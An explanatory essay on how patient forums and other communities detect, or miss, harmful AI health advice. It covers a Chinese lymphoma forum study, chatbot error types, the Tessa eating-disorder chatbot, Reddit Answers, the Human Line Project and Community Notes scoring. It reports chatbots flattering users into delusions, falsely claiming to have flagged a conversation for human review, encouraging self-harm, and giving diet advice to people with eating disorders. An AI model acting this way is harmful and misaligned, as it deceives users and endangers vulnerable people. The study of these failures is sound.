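Recognising that an AI wrote an answer is a different skill from recognising that the answer is wrong. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested only the first in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*. They gave 252 people in the UK three health questions each, with replies from either a verified medical professional on Reddit or GPT-3.5, and asked them to judge who wrote each reply. Participants averaged 2.0 out of 3 for replies about back pain and 1.4 for replies about diabetes, where guessing would give 1.5. People who had the condition, or lived with someone who did, were no better than others, and training with annotated examples made no difference.

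Many participants took warmth as a sign of a human writer. Twenty-nine comments on the AI's diabetes advice mentioned its emotional qualities, compared with one comment on its back pain advice. When asked how to make a reply seem more human, one participant suggested cutting the "vagueness, waffle and arse-covering".

Shulman and colleagues may have made the AI replies harder to recognise than they would be on a forum by limiting their length and removing disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor". In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers from doctors and ChatGPT to questions about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of expertise recognised the 70 chatbot answers almost every time. Length was probably a strong clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the doctors'.

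Neither result shows whether peers would notice dangerous advice. A member can recognize a chatbot's style and still believe the advice, or mistake the text for a doctor's and still see that the dose is wrong. Identifying AI text matters most when someone posts it as their own, since someone who asks for help with a chatbot's answer has usually already said where it came from.

Knowing the source can still change how people judge an answer. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three doctors who knew the source of each answer scored the AI answers well below those written by other doctors. Six doctors who did not know the source found no significant difference between the two. On a forum, labelling an answer as AI might make knowledgeable members look harder for errors, or it might lead them to blame the AI for an error it did not make.

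### The lymphoma forum House086

*Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (Feng He, 2026) describes a thread in which a frightened patient urgently asked for help reading some numbers. A chatbot had analysed their medical reports and produced an alarming interpretation. Other members looked at screenshots of the reports, reassured the patient and offered practical suggestions. Only one reply suggested that the AI might have misread the report, and the discussion moved on.

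That reply was probably wrong. When He later inspected the uploaded image, the laboratory value was abnormal enough to cause concern, and there was no sign that the chatbot had misread it. The reassurance may have helped the patient calm down and act, but the person who gave it blamed the AI without checking whether it had made a mistake.

The thread comes from House086, China's largest online community for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their caregivers. It dates from 2011 and had more than 166,000 members in May 2026. To find discussions of AI, He searched for general terms such as "AI" and "large language model" and for the names of chatbots, including ChatGPT and the Chinese services DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi. A first manual screening left 409 threads.

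The researcher then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn each thread into a structured record, based on its text and any words in its screenshots. Each record covered who first mentioned AI, what they had used it for, how they felt about it and what they wanted from the forum. It also covered whether the replies met that need and, separately, the repliers' attitude to the AI. He avoided ChatGPT and DeepSeek because members often discussed them. He checked every record by hand against the original thread.

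Thirteen threads were irrelevant, including some in which "AI" meant the drawing program Adobe Illustrator. Removing these, along with 45 from a single account that kept promoting two AI tools and 14 from before ChatGPT's release, left 337 threads.

AI threads were rare but growing, from fewer than two a month between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024 to more than 17 a month after that, as DeepSeek became popular. House086 has more than three million threads, an average of roughly 17,000 a month since it began. If the forum is still about that busy, only about one thread in a thousand involves an acknowledged use of AI. The real share is higher if members use chatbots without mentioning them.

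Patients brought up AI in 56% of the 337 threads, and caregivers did in 35%. In the rest, it was forum administrators, experienced patient advocates or doctors posting through official accounts. Members had used AI for information, such as an explanation of a test report, in 83% of threads. In 23% they wanted a second opinion on a doctor's advice or a care decision, and in 9% comfort, company or entertainment. Some threads involved more than one of these uses.

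Of the people who brought up AI, 62% described a favourable experience. But 17% were overwhelmed, meaning that the AI's output had set off or worsened panic, overloaded them with information or left them unable to decide. Among caregivers, the share was 22%. Only 6%, or 20 people, rejected or criticised the AI, so members seldom came to House086 to complain that a chatbot was wrong.

### Helping the person without checking the answer

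In 82% of threads, other members responded at least partly to what the person wanted. In 73%, nobody commented on the AI at all.

| Threads | Number | AI not addressed | Cautious | Dismissive | Supportive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 337 | 73% | 13% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Poster wanted help judging between sources | 76 | 71% | 24% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Poster was overwhelmed by AI | 57 | 67% | 28% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
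| Poster described AI favourably | 210 | 73% | 10% | 1% | 14% | 2% |

The 73% includes threads with no replies, and many posters only wanted to share something. But excluding the 62 threads in which nobody addressed what the poster wanted lowers the figure only to 68%.

The result in the second row is harder to explain, because these posters had asked members to judge between sources such as a doctor and a chatbot. An AI answer was one of those sources in 69 of the 76 threads, yet nobody addressed the AI in 71% of them. One caregiver had received conflicting advice from Doubao and DeepSeek about whether to continue a treatment after a worrying side effect. Members described how they had handled side effects themselves and when they had sought professional help, but made little attempt to settle which chatbot was right.

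He attributes this to members' habit of judging advice by who gives it and what that person has lived through. A chatbot has no history with the illness, so members can't judge it this way and focus instead on the patient, whose situation they understand. Members of TuDiabetes, by contrast, negotiated over conflicting information. The people of House086 also worked through uncertainty together, but they seldom treated the AI's answer as something to work through.

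When members did mention the AI, their attitude tended to match the poster's. Supportive replies appeared in 14% of threads where the poster described AI favourably and in none where the poster was overwhelmed or critical. Caution was nearly three times as common when the poster was overwhelmed as when they were pleased. This may be because the pleased posters had better answers. But if members mainly follow the poster's attitude, they will be less likely to challenge a wrong answer that the poster likes, such as false reassurance, than one that scares them.

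Cautious replies included general scepticism and advice to verify the answer or ask a doctor, and dismissive replies included remarks such as "AI is nonsense". A member could write either kind without reading the chatbot's answer, so the 15% of threads with cautious or dismissive replies does not measure how often members detected errors.

In one clear case, members caught a specific claim. A caregiver asked whether the national insurance system had begun to cover an expensive lymphoma drug, and later explained that the information came from a chatbot. One member could not find the news online, another confirmed that patients still paid the full price, and an authority on the forum bluntly rejected the claim. Members had also learned to distrust AI-generated rankings of hospitals and treatments, or at least to point out what they left out.

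### Whether this counts as oversight

There is a good argument that members were doing what mattered most. One young caregiver had shown an AI tool a parent's radiology report before doctors had confirmed lymphoma, and the tool replied that survival was unlikely. Members described their own fear and recovery, and some said that AI had frightened them in the same way. The caregiver came to accept that they should wait for the pathology results, see a specialist, and not let an AI that "often talks nonsense" scare them. It made little difference to this family whether anyone could identify the AI's exact mistake.

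Forum members can also protect a patient when the AI is right, if they address the medical question instead of automatically siding with the doctor. In another thread, a doctor had advised a lymphoma patient against a treatment for a second condition, while an AI had strongly recommended it and supplied references. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms, only one of which carried particular risks for people with weakened immune systems. The patient later saw other clinicians, who acted in line with the AI's advice.

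The objection is that overseeing an AI requires someone to judge it, and none of this does. If members give sound advice without mentioning the chatbot's mistake, the poster may do the right thing this time but trust the same chatbot next week. Someone else who received the same answer could read the thread without learning that it was wrong. A developer searching House086 for chatbot faults would mostly find worried posts and kind replies that don't identify a particular answer as false. The opening thread does contain such a statement, but it would lead the developer to look for a misreading that probably never happened.

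Forum members were as unreliable in giving credit as in assigning blame. In the thread about the two forms of treatment, nobody acknowledged the AI's contribution, even though its advice had held up. This has been called "convenient misattribution". A company that relied on such threads would learn little about its model's failures or successes.

Members also hid their AI use from other people who might have checked the answers. One member urged others never to confront a doctor with an AI's answer, and the few clinicians who discussed the subject on the forum mostly disapproved of patients using AI. A patient who hides the chatbot's role may still get good care, but the doctor loses the chance to notice any mistake the chatbot made.

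House086 therefore protected patients much better than it oversaw AI. In some threads the protection counted as correction, because the person learned not to rely on what the AI had told them. Members rarely detected a specific error in the threads He describes, and nothing in those threads counts as escalation.

The author did not determine how many of the AI answers were wrong. Silence about a correct answer is not a failure, so the 73% cannot be compared with the share of human errors that members correct in other forums. The author alone designed the categories and checked the records, and no second person coded them independently. He also has a relative with cancer and had observed the forum for a long time, which helps in understanding its customs but may have influenced which threads seemed important to him. His checks would have caught obvious mistakes by Claude, but coders could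 easily disagree about judgments such as whether a reply "partly" met someone's need.

The study also covers only what members chose to post. It would miss people who got a reassuring answer and stayed at home, and anyone who never mentioned AI. One Chinese cancer forum cannot represent all patient communities. Members of House086 routinely discuss treatment plans and pathology reports, which some groups discourage. The Danish diabetes groups, where members used links to dispute a nurse's advice, might be more willing to dispute a chatbot's.

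### Which errors peers are likely to see

Peers are more likely to notice some kinds of error than others. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the errors chatbots make. The researchers put 222 questions about general medicine, women's health and children to four chatbots in late 2024, and doctors reviewed the 888 answers. The doctors found problems in 22% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 32% from GPT-4o and 43% from Llama (almost all from version 3.1). The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 14% across the chatbots. Current models may do better, but the examples still show how advice can go wrong. The study did not test whether patients could spot these errors, so what follows is an inference from the examples and from how forum members behave.

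Peers should be good at spotting advice that contradicts something they do every day. Gemini recommended breastfeeding straight after pumping to maintain milk supply. This order is wrong, because pumping has just emptied the breast and the baby may get too little. Many members of a breastfeeding group would know that from experience. The House086 members who knew what their drug cost were in a similar position. Both claims are specific, and members have either tested them or can look them up.

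False statements about biology are harder for forum members to catch. Gemini said that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from an affected breast, but that milk could give the baby a fatal infection. Few members of a breastfeeding group will have faced that situation. They might assume that expressing milk avoids the danger, so the answer would look sensibly cautious.

Omissions are even harder to spot, because nothing in the answer is false. Each chatbot left important information out of 18% to 22% of its answers, and a reader has to know what a complete answer would contain to notice. When someone asked why the glands in their neck were swollen, Gemini listed common causes such as ear infections but left out cancer. Somebody on a lymphoma forum, where swollen glands are a familiar warning sign, would probably mention it within minutes, while members of a parenting forum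 might just add more stories about ear infections. Peers can therefore spot omissions within their shared experience, as the members who found gaps in the hospital rankings did, but that experience is narrow.

A group can also share the mistaken assumption behind a question. Someone asked how to treat sciatica, a nerve pain, in pregnancy, and GPT-4o's answer gave ways to relieve it but didn't mention that the back pain might be a sign of early labour. People who answer in a pregnancy group are likely to have had sciatica themselves. They could recommend stretches that worked for them, and their agreement would make the self-diagnosis look more certain.

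The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's circumstances when the answer depended on them. Gemini suggested potassium-rich foods to someone who wanted to lower their blood pressure quickly. These foods are reasonable for many people but can cause dangerous heart rhythms in those who have chronic kidney disease or take certain medicines. A member of a kidney group would probably object. In other forums, someone would first have to ask about the person's kidneys, and a reader who sees good general advice has no obvious reason to ask.

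Peers have an advantage here if they ask questions. When a parent told GPT-4o that their child had swallowed a penny, it answered without checking that the object was a penny. If it was a button battery, doctors would need to remove it urgently. A member who asked "Are you sure it was a coin?" would help more than several who agreed that coins usually pass.

Questions also matter when a poster understates their condition. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on 60 medical cases, each in 16 variations, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The service was more likely to recommend less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or mentioned friends or family who did, TechTarget reports in *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. Someone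 who tells a chatbot that their chest pain is probably nothing will probably tell a forum the same, and members who rely on that description could repeat the error. They are more likely to catch it if they ask how long the pain has lasted and whether it is getting worse.

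## Which harmful AI advice have communities exposed?

Members of House086 rarely identified a specific error in a chatbot's answer. People in other communities have identified such errors, published their evidence and in some cases forced a change. Three cases are documented well enough to follow step by step.

### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. University researchers designed it to help prevent eating disorders in people at risk, and it could give only answers they had written in advance. NEDA began offering it in February 2022. Later that year Cass, the company that ran the software, added generative AI, which let Tessa compose new answers. Cass said its contract allowed this, while NEDA said nobody had consulted it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue*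 (2023).

Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) dates the first known complaint to October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder organisation, reported screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. The wording soon disappeared. Cass said it had been one of the prewritten answers, but a leader of the original design team denied writing it. Cass also said it had fixed a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, after NEDA reported it, but NEDA's chief executive said she didn't know which incident Cass meant.

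In May 2023, news reports that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa led many people to try the chatbot. One was Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood and worked as a consultant in the field. Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Maxwell said this might sound harmless to most people. Doctors told the press that this goal is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for those with a disorder such as anorexia.

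Maxwell described the conversation on Instagram on 29 May. NEDA's vice-president for communications commented, "this is a flat out lie", according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023). The same executive had earlier assured a reporter that Tessa "can't go off script", according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. After Maxwell sent screenshots, the executive briefly apologised and deleted the comments.

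Other people then reproduced the fault. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Tessa she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised her against losing weight. Tessa still gave her a number of calories to cut. Jamie Drago, who worked for a treatment company, got similar advice. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down and thanked the "community members" who had raised the problem. It said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had rechecked all its content.

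The denial may have been sincere. NEDA's chief executive said the charity believed Tessa was still running on the original closed system. If so, the screenshots both supported Maxwell's account and showed NEDA that it was wrong about its own product.

Cass later examined the 25,000 messages exchanged with Tessa over that holiday weekend and judged about 25 of them unhealthy, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). NEDA's chief executive said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaining to the charity. That claim is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's complaint seven months earlier.

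Without waiting for complaints, seven of the researchers who built Tessa read its conversations every month from December 2019 to May 2020 (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). They found harmful replies even among the prewritten answers. When one user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight, Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident. The team replaced many of these automatic compliments with neutral wording, and found only minor errors in the 26,305 user comments received after 10 March 2020.

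All this reading took at most 60 hours. Each reviewer got 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month and read them in two hours or less. Over the holiday weekend, Cass found that about one message in 1,000 was unhealthy. At that rate, a monthly batch would have contained four or five such messages. The usual rate was probably lower, because many of the weekend's visitors were deliberately asking about weight loss. But a few hours of routine reading after Cass added generative AI could have revealed that Tessa was no longer limited to scripted replies.

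### Reddit Answers

Reddit Answers is Reddit's AI tool, which composes replies from users' posts. In October 2025, someone reading r/FamilyMedicine in Reddit's app noticed a suggested AI answer headed "Approaches to pain management without opioids", according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. The answer recommended kratom, a herbal extract that US regulators warn can cause liver damage and seizures.

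Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes a moderator and healthcare worker who described the tool's answers in a subreddit about moderation. The first post it cited on chronic pain urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom. When the moderator then asked about medical uses of heroin, one answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services, but another led to a post by someone who said heroin had saved their life and controlled their pain. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that a question about fever in newborns produced dangerous advice mixed with correct steps.

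The healthcare worker could see that the kratom advice came from a Reddit user's post because the tool cited its sources. Most chatbot answers are harder to trace. Other moderators of health subreddits joined the complaint, saying they could not turn the feature off or flag bad answers. The healthcare worker also worried that readers would assume the subreddit endorsed whatever appeared beneath its posts.

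Reddit doesn't appear to have disputed any of this. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company would stop showing related answers on sensitive topics beneath posts. By about 16 October, less than a week after the episode began, a Reddit administrator had announced changes "based on this feedback".

The change affected where the answers appeared, but Reddit did not say it had corrected the answers themselves, so someone who asked the tool the same question directly might still have received the same advice. Moderators did not get the opt-out they had asked for, and Reddit did not immediately reply when Engadget asked which topics it considered sensitive. On 18 October, a notice at the top of r/FamilyMedicine still told members to disregard anything from Reddit Answers.

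### The Human Line Project

Anyone could see from a single screenshot that Tessa's diet plan or the heroin advice was harmful. But some harmful advice builds up over weeks of private conversation, and no single message looks as alarming.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next three weeks and more than a million words, it persuaded him that he had discovered mathematics capable of breaking encryption. He stopped believing this after he put its claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an analysis of the full conversation by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do.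 Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support team several times, describing the harm and including excerpts. According to Adler, most of the replies were generic or missed the point, and some offered advice on personalisation settings.

A relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited the people who wrote them to fill in a Google form. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and received around ten responses, six of which described a death or a hospital stay, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Brisson, Brooks and two others started a group chat on Reddit, which later moved to the chat platform Discord and became the support group of Brisson's organisation, the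 Human Line Project.

The project's staff and volunteers searched Reddit and other forums for accounts of harm and sent questionnaires to the people affected or their relatives, The Logic reports. The project had collected nearly 250 cases when Dupré profiled the group in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, and Brisson later told Futurism the number was 350. The support group grew from four people to about 400, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

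Comparing stories also helped some people see that their own chatbot was wrong. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy. He then saw Brooks on television describing very similar claims. A chatbot that tells a man he is uniquely qualified to save the world can be persuasive, but much less so once he learns that it has told other people the same thing. No member could find this evidence alone, because it comes from the similarity between different people's conversations.

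Brisson and Brooks told Dupré that the method works best for people who have already begun to doubt. Scientific delusions can sometimes be disproved, but this is much harder with spiritual ones. Brooks said that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he got another from someone insisting that their discovery was real. Early on, several people who were still delusional joined the group and posted long AI-written messages defending their beliefs, so moderators began interviewing newcomers by video before admitting them.

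### What the group gave researchers

Outside researchers normally cannot see chatbot conversations. The Human Line Project gave them a way to reach people willing to describe what had happened or share their logs.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. People who said a chatbot had harmed them wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Brisson co-wrote the paper, but clinicians at King's College London coded the reports independently. They found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Seventeen per cent of the 185 reports mentioned losing a job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

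Relatives and friends were 38 percentage points more likely than the people affected to report a loss of insight, meaning that the person could not recognise that something was wrong. This may be partly because relatives report more severe cases, but it also suggests why a community that includes families can detect failures that users cannot. Nobody verified the reports, and the raters agreed only moderately about which ones described delusions. Morrin and colleagues therefore call their findings "preliminary signal detection", meaning that they justify further investigation but do not prove a cause or show how common the harm is.

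Conversation logs are stronger evidence than memories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 19 users, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants came through the Human Line Project, which first removed identifying details. Others answered a survey the researchers advertised, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of messages came from chats with GPT-4o and 12% from chats with GPT-5. GPT-4o's excessive flattery had already caused trouble for OpenAI.

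The team read the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as express suicidal thoughts or imply that the chatbot is sentient. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well every message fitted each code, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. A code usually applied if the score was at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about self-harm and violence.

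Gemini marked 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The sycophancy figure overstates the problem because it counts summarising what the user had said, which chatbots did in 36% of their messages and which is often harmless.

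When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Such messages might keep people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation might be more likely to write them.

The findings about crises are the most worrying. Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressed violent thoughts. In response to the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another.

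One log also shows why a correction from other people may fail. A user showed the chatbot articles and comments from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

The paper's percentages may be too high. To check Gemini's work, people coded 280 randomly chosen messages. Gemini applied the code being checked to 49 of them, but a majority of human raters did so for only 25. If the same happened across the whole collection, many behaviours were roughly half as common as the paper reports. The totals also depend on very few people, since one user's logs contain 31% of all the messages and three users' logs contain 57%.

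The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it cannot show how unusual these conversations were. Delusions appeared in every log the researchers kept because they excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study is most useful as a detailed record of how chatbots behaved in conversations that ended badly. Almost nobody outside the companies could have examined such a record before the group and the journalists put people in touch with researchers.

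*DelusionEval* (2026) has since turned the logs into a test. It uses transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals to build 677 conversation histories, and checks how other chatbots respond to them. It found that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of such spirals. Researchers can now check each new model for a fault that one person encountered only after weeks of private conversation.

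### What helped a report succeed

All three cases involved someone with relevant experience, but so did some reports that achieved little. Comparing individual reports is more informative than comparing whole cases.

| Report | Relevant experience | Evidence | Could others repeat it? | Press attention at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostroff on Tessa, 2022 | Eating disorder professional | Screenshots | Unknown | None known | Wording removed quickly |
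| Maxwell on Tessa, 2023 | Former patient and consultant | Screenshots | Yes, within a day | Heavy | Chatbot withdrawn in under 24 hours |
| Moderator on Reddit Answers, 2025 | Family medicine | Written account of answers and their sources | Partly | Yes | Some answers hidden within days |
| Brooks to OpenAI, 2025 | Had been through it | Conversation excerpts | Not easily | None at first | Mostly generic replies |

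Relevant experience matters most when advice is harmful only to certain people. A recommendation to take heroin would alarm many readers without medical training, but far fewer would object to advice to lose a pound or two a week. It took people familiar with eating disorders to see the danger in that advice.

Screenshots were decisive against NEDA because it had called Maxwell a liar. But Brooks also sent excerpts, with little result, so evidence is not enough unless someone with the authority to act reads and understands it. An excerpt from a very long conversation is also harder to judge than a calorie target, because the harm may depend on everything that came before it.

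Reproducing a fault makes it much harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding or a forgery. Conason and Drago were able to reproduce Tessa's because the topic that triggered it, weight loss, was easy to guess. Nobody could have confirmed Brooks's account so quickly. *DelusionEval* shows that logs can make such a fault testable, but doing so took a research team many months.

Some reports got better results than others. All four concerned a product with an identifiable operator, but the operators differed in what they could easily do. Tessa was a free extra on a charity's website, and NEDA could remove it in an evening while still arguing with Cass about who was to blame. Reddit could hide a feature on some pages. OpenAI was unlikely to withdraw ChatGPT over one man's complaint, and a proper fix would have required changing how the model behaved in long conversations.

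Ostroff's complaint led to a small repair without press attention. The repair removed one phrase and left Tessa running, apparently without prompting a wider check. In Maxwell's case, news about the helpline sent critical and knowledgeable people to the chatbot before anyone had found the fault. In the Reddit case, moderators' complaints and reporters' questions came within days of each other, so it is unclear which had more influence. Reddit also depends on volunteer moderators to run its communities, which gives them leverage that an ordinary ChatGPT user lacks.

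Four reports are too few to show which conditions are essential, but they suggest that an ordinary user with a complicated complaint and no publicity is in the weakest position. Most people harmed by chatbots are probably in that position.

### False alarms and missed failures

Communities and their members also raise false alarms. Before Brooks recovered, he contacted government authorities in the United States and Canada about cybersecurity threats that ChatGPT had invented. Two of the 19 users whom Moore and colleagues studied also felt they had to share their supposed discoveries with authorities such as scientific institutions. These warnings came from individuals under a chatbot's influence, and no community had endorsed them, but they still create a problem for anyone who receives reports. Brooks made his justified complaint to OpenAI within months of his false warnings, and both relied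 on long conversations with ChatGPT. A busy support worker might have struggled to tell which deserved attention.

In a milder example, a member of the lymphoma forum blamed a chatbot for misreading a report that it had probably read correctly. False alarms like this rarely make the news because they have no consequences. NEDA's first response to Maxwell shows the opposite risk, that an operator will treat a user's true complaint as false.

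Missed failures are harder to document, but Tessa's was probably missed for a while. Cass added generative AI in 2022, and nobody publicly exposed the problem until the end of May 2023. During that time, Tessa may have given diet advice to people who were at risk of an eating disorder and therefore less able to recognise it as harmful.

Communities also learned of the delusion cases late. In the reports studied by Morrin and colleagues that gave a duration, symptoms had typically lasted four months. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. As in the bromide case, the advice was private while it was doing harm, so no peer community could challenge it.

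### Why exposed cases cannot give a success rate

Tessa, Reddit Answers and the Human Line Project are well known because communities succeeded in exposing harmful AI advice. These cases prove that communities can detect such advice, but they don't show how often this happens. An outsider would know of the same three cases whether communities had exposed three of four serious failures or three of 400.

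Selection bias also distorts the comparison of what helped. Press attention may look essential partly because cases without it rarely become known. Even the less effective reports are known only because of later publicity. Ostroff's complaint surfaced when reporters looked into Tessa's history after Maxwell's post, and Adler examined Brooks's messages to OpenAI after reading about him in the news. Other people may have sent equally good reports that led to unannounced fixes or to nothing.

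OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of mania or psychosis. The Human Line Project's 350 cases amount to about one for every 1,600 of these users. This ratio isn't a detection rate for delusions, because many of the users may have been ill for reasons unconnected with ChatGPT, and some of the project's cases involved other chatbots or other kinds of harm.

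Measuring how often a chatbot fails requires counting failures without relying on complaints, as Chan and colleagues did when they read Tessa's conversations. Cass could report that about 25 of the weekend's 25,000 messages were unhealthy because it had all of them. Maxwell had only her own conversation, and she pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many earlier users had received the same advice.

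## What does Community Notes show about correction by crowds?

Community Notes, a correction system on X (formerly Twitter), leaves a much fuller record than Tessa or Reddit Answers. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them to decide which ones everyone sees. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that scores them, so researchers can count the corrections that never appeared as well as those that did.

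### How a note reaches the public

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that their rating score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. Once the score reaches 5, they can propose a note on any post. Other users can request a note, and if enough do, X alerts contributors whose earlier notes did well.

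At first only contributors see a proposed note. They rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and software rescores all notes every hour. When a note meets the standard, the software waits at least 30 minutes before showing it, to let more ratings arrive. The wait can last up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its helpful status, according to a March 2025 version of X's documentation. If the note still qualifies, it appears beneath the post for everyone. Later ratings can still remove it, but its status becomes permanent two weeks after the note was created.

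X states on its help page that its staff cannot edit notes, and that it will not label or remove a post that has a note unless the post breaks its rules. Community Notes therefore shows readers a correction without escalating the problem to anyone who must act on it. The person who wrote the post can still respond, and the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports that users were 32% more likely to delete their posts when those posts carried a public note.

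### How the score works

An early version of the system used a simple vote, in which 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". This favours whichever side has more raters. X replaced it with bridging-based ranking, which selects notes that people who usually disagree rate as helpful. The original method comes from *Birdwatch* (2022), by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who worked at Twitter when the system was still called Birdwatch.

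Their model predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the global average, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate generously.
- iₙ is the note term, the helpfulness that remains after allowing for everything else. This is the note's score.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint factor and fₙ is the note's. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the model expects a higher rating. If the signs differ, it expects a lower one.

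Nobody tells the software who is on the left or the right. It works out the viewpoint factors from past ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar ones. It looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible, summed over all the ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part measures how badly the model predicts the ratings, and the other two penalise large values. The penalty on a note term is five times the penalty on a viewpoint factor of the same size. The software therefore attributes support for a note to shared viewpoints where possible, and gives the note a high score only when people with different viewpoints like it.

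The threshold for publishing a note has stayed the same since 2022. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must score at least 0.40, have a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Since November 2025, a second model, the "Gaussian scorer", has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

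### A worked example

Suppose the global average is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous, so every rater term is zero. Raters hold one of two viewpoints, with factors of +1 and −1. Real viewpoint factors vary continuously, but two groups are enough to show how the method works. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

Note A mocks a politician, and most of its raters are the politician's opponents. All 36 raters on the +1 side find it helpful, and all four on the −1 side do not. Note B corrects a figure and links to a source. Twenty people from each side rate it, and 16 on each side find it helpful. A simple vote would favour Note A, with 90% helpful ratings against Note B's 80%.

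To match Note A's ratings, the model must satisfy 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for the first group and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for the second. Adding the two equations gives iₙ = 0.2, so fₙ = 0.5. Both groups give Note B an average rating of 0.8, so iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. Note A's popularity depends mostly on who rated it.

The penalties then pull these values towards zero, more strongly when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as adding about nine ratings (8.97) in which the note showed no helpfulness of its own. For a note with no viewpoint and k ratings, this multiplies the score by k / (k + 8.97). Note B's score falls from 0.5 to 0.41, which is just enough to pass. Recalculating both of Note A's values with the penalties gives a score of 0.15 and a viewpoint factor of 0.51, so it fails on both.

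| Note | Raters on each side | Rated helpful | Score (iₙ) | Viewpoint factor (fₙ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 and 4 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.51 | Not shown |
| B | 20 and 20 | 80% | 0.41 | 0 | Shown |
| B, with half as many ratings | 10 and 10 | 80% | 0.35 | 0 | Not shown yet |

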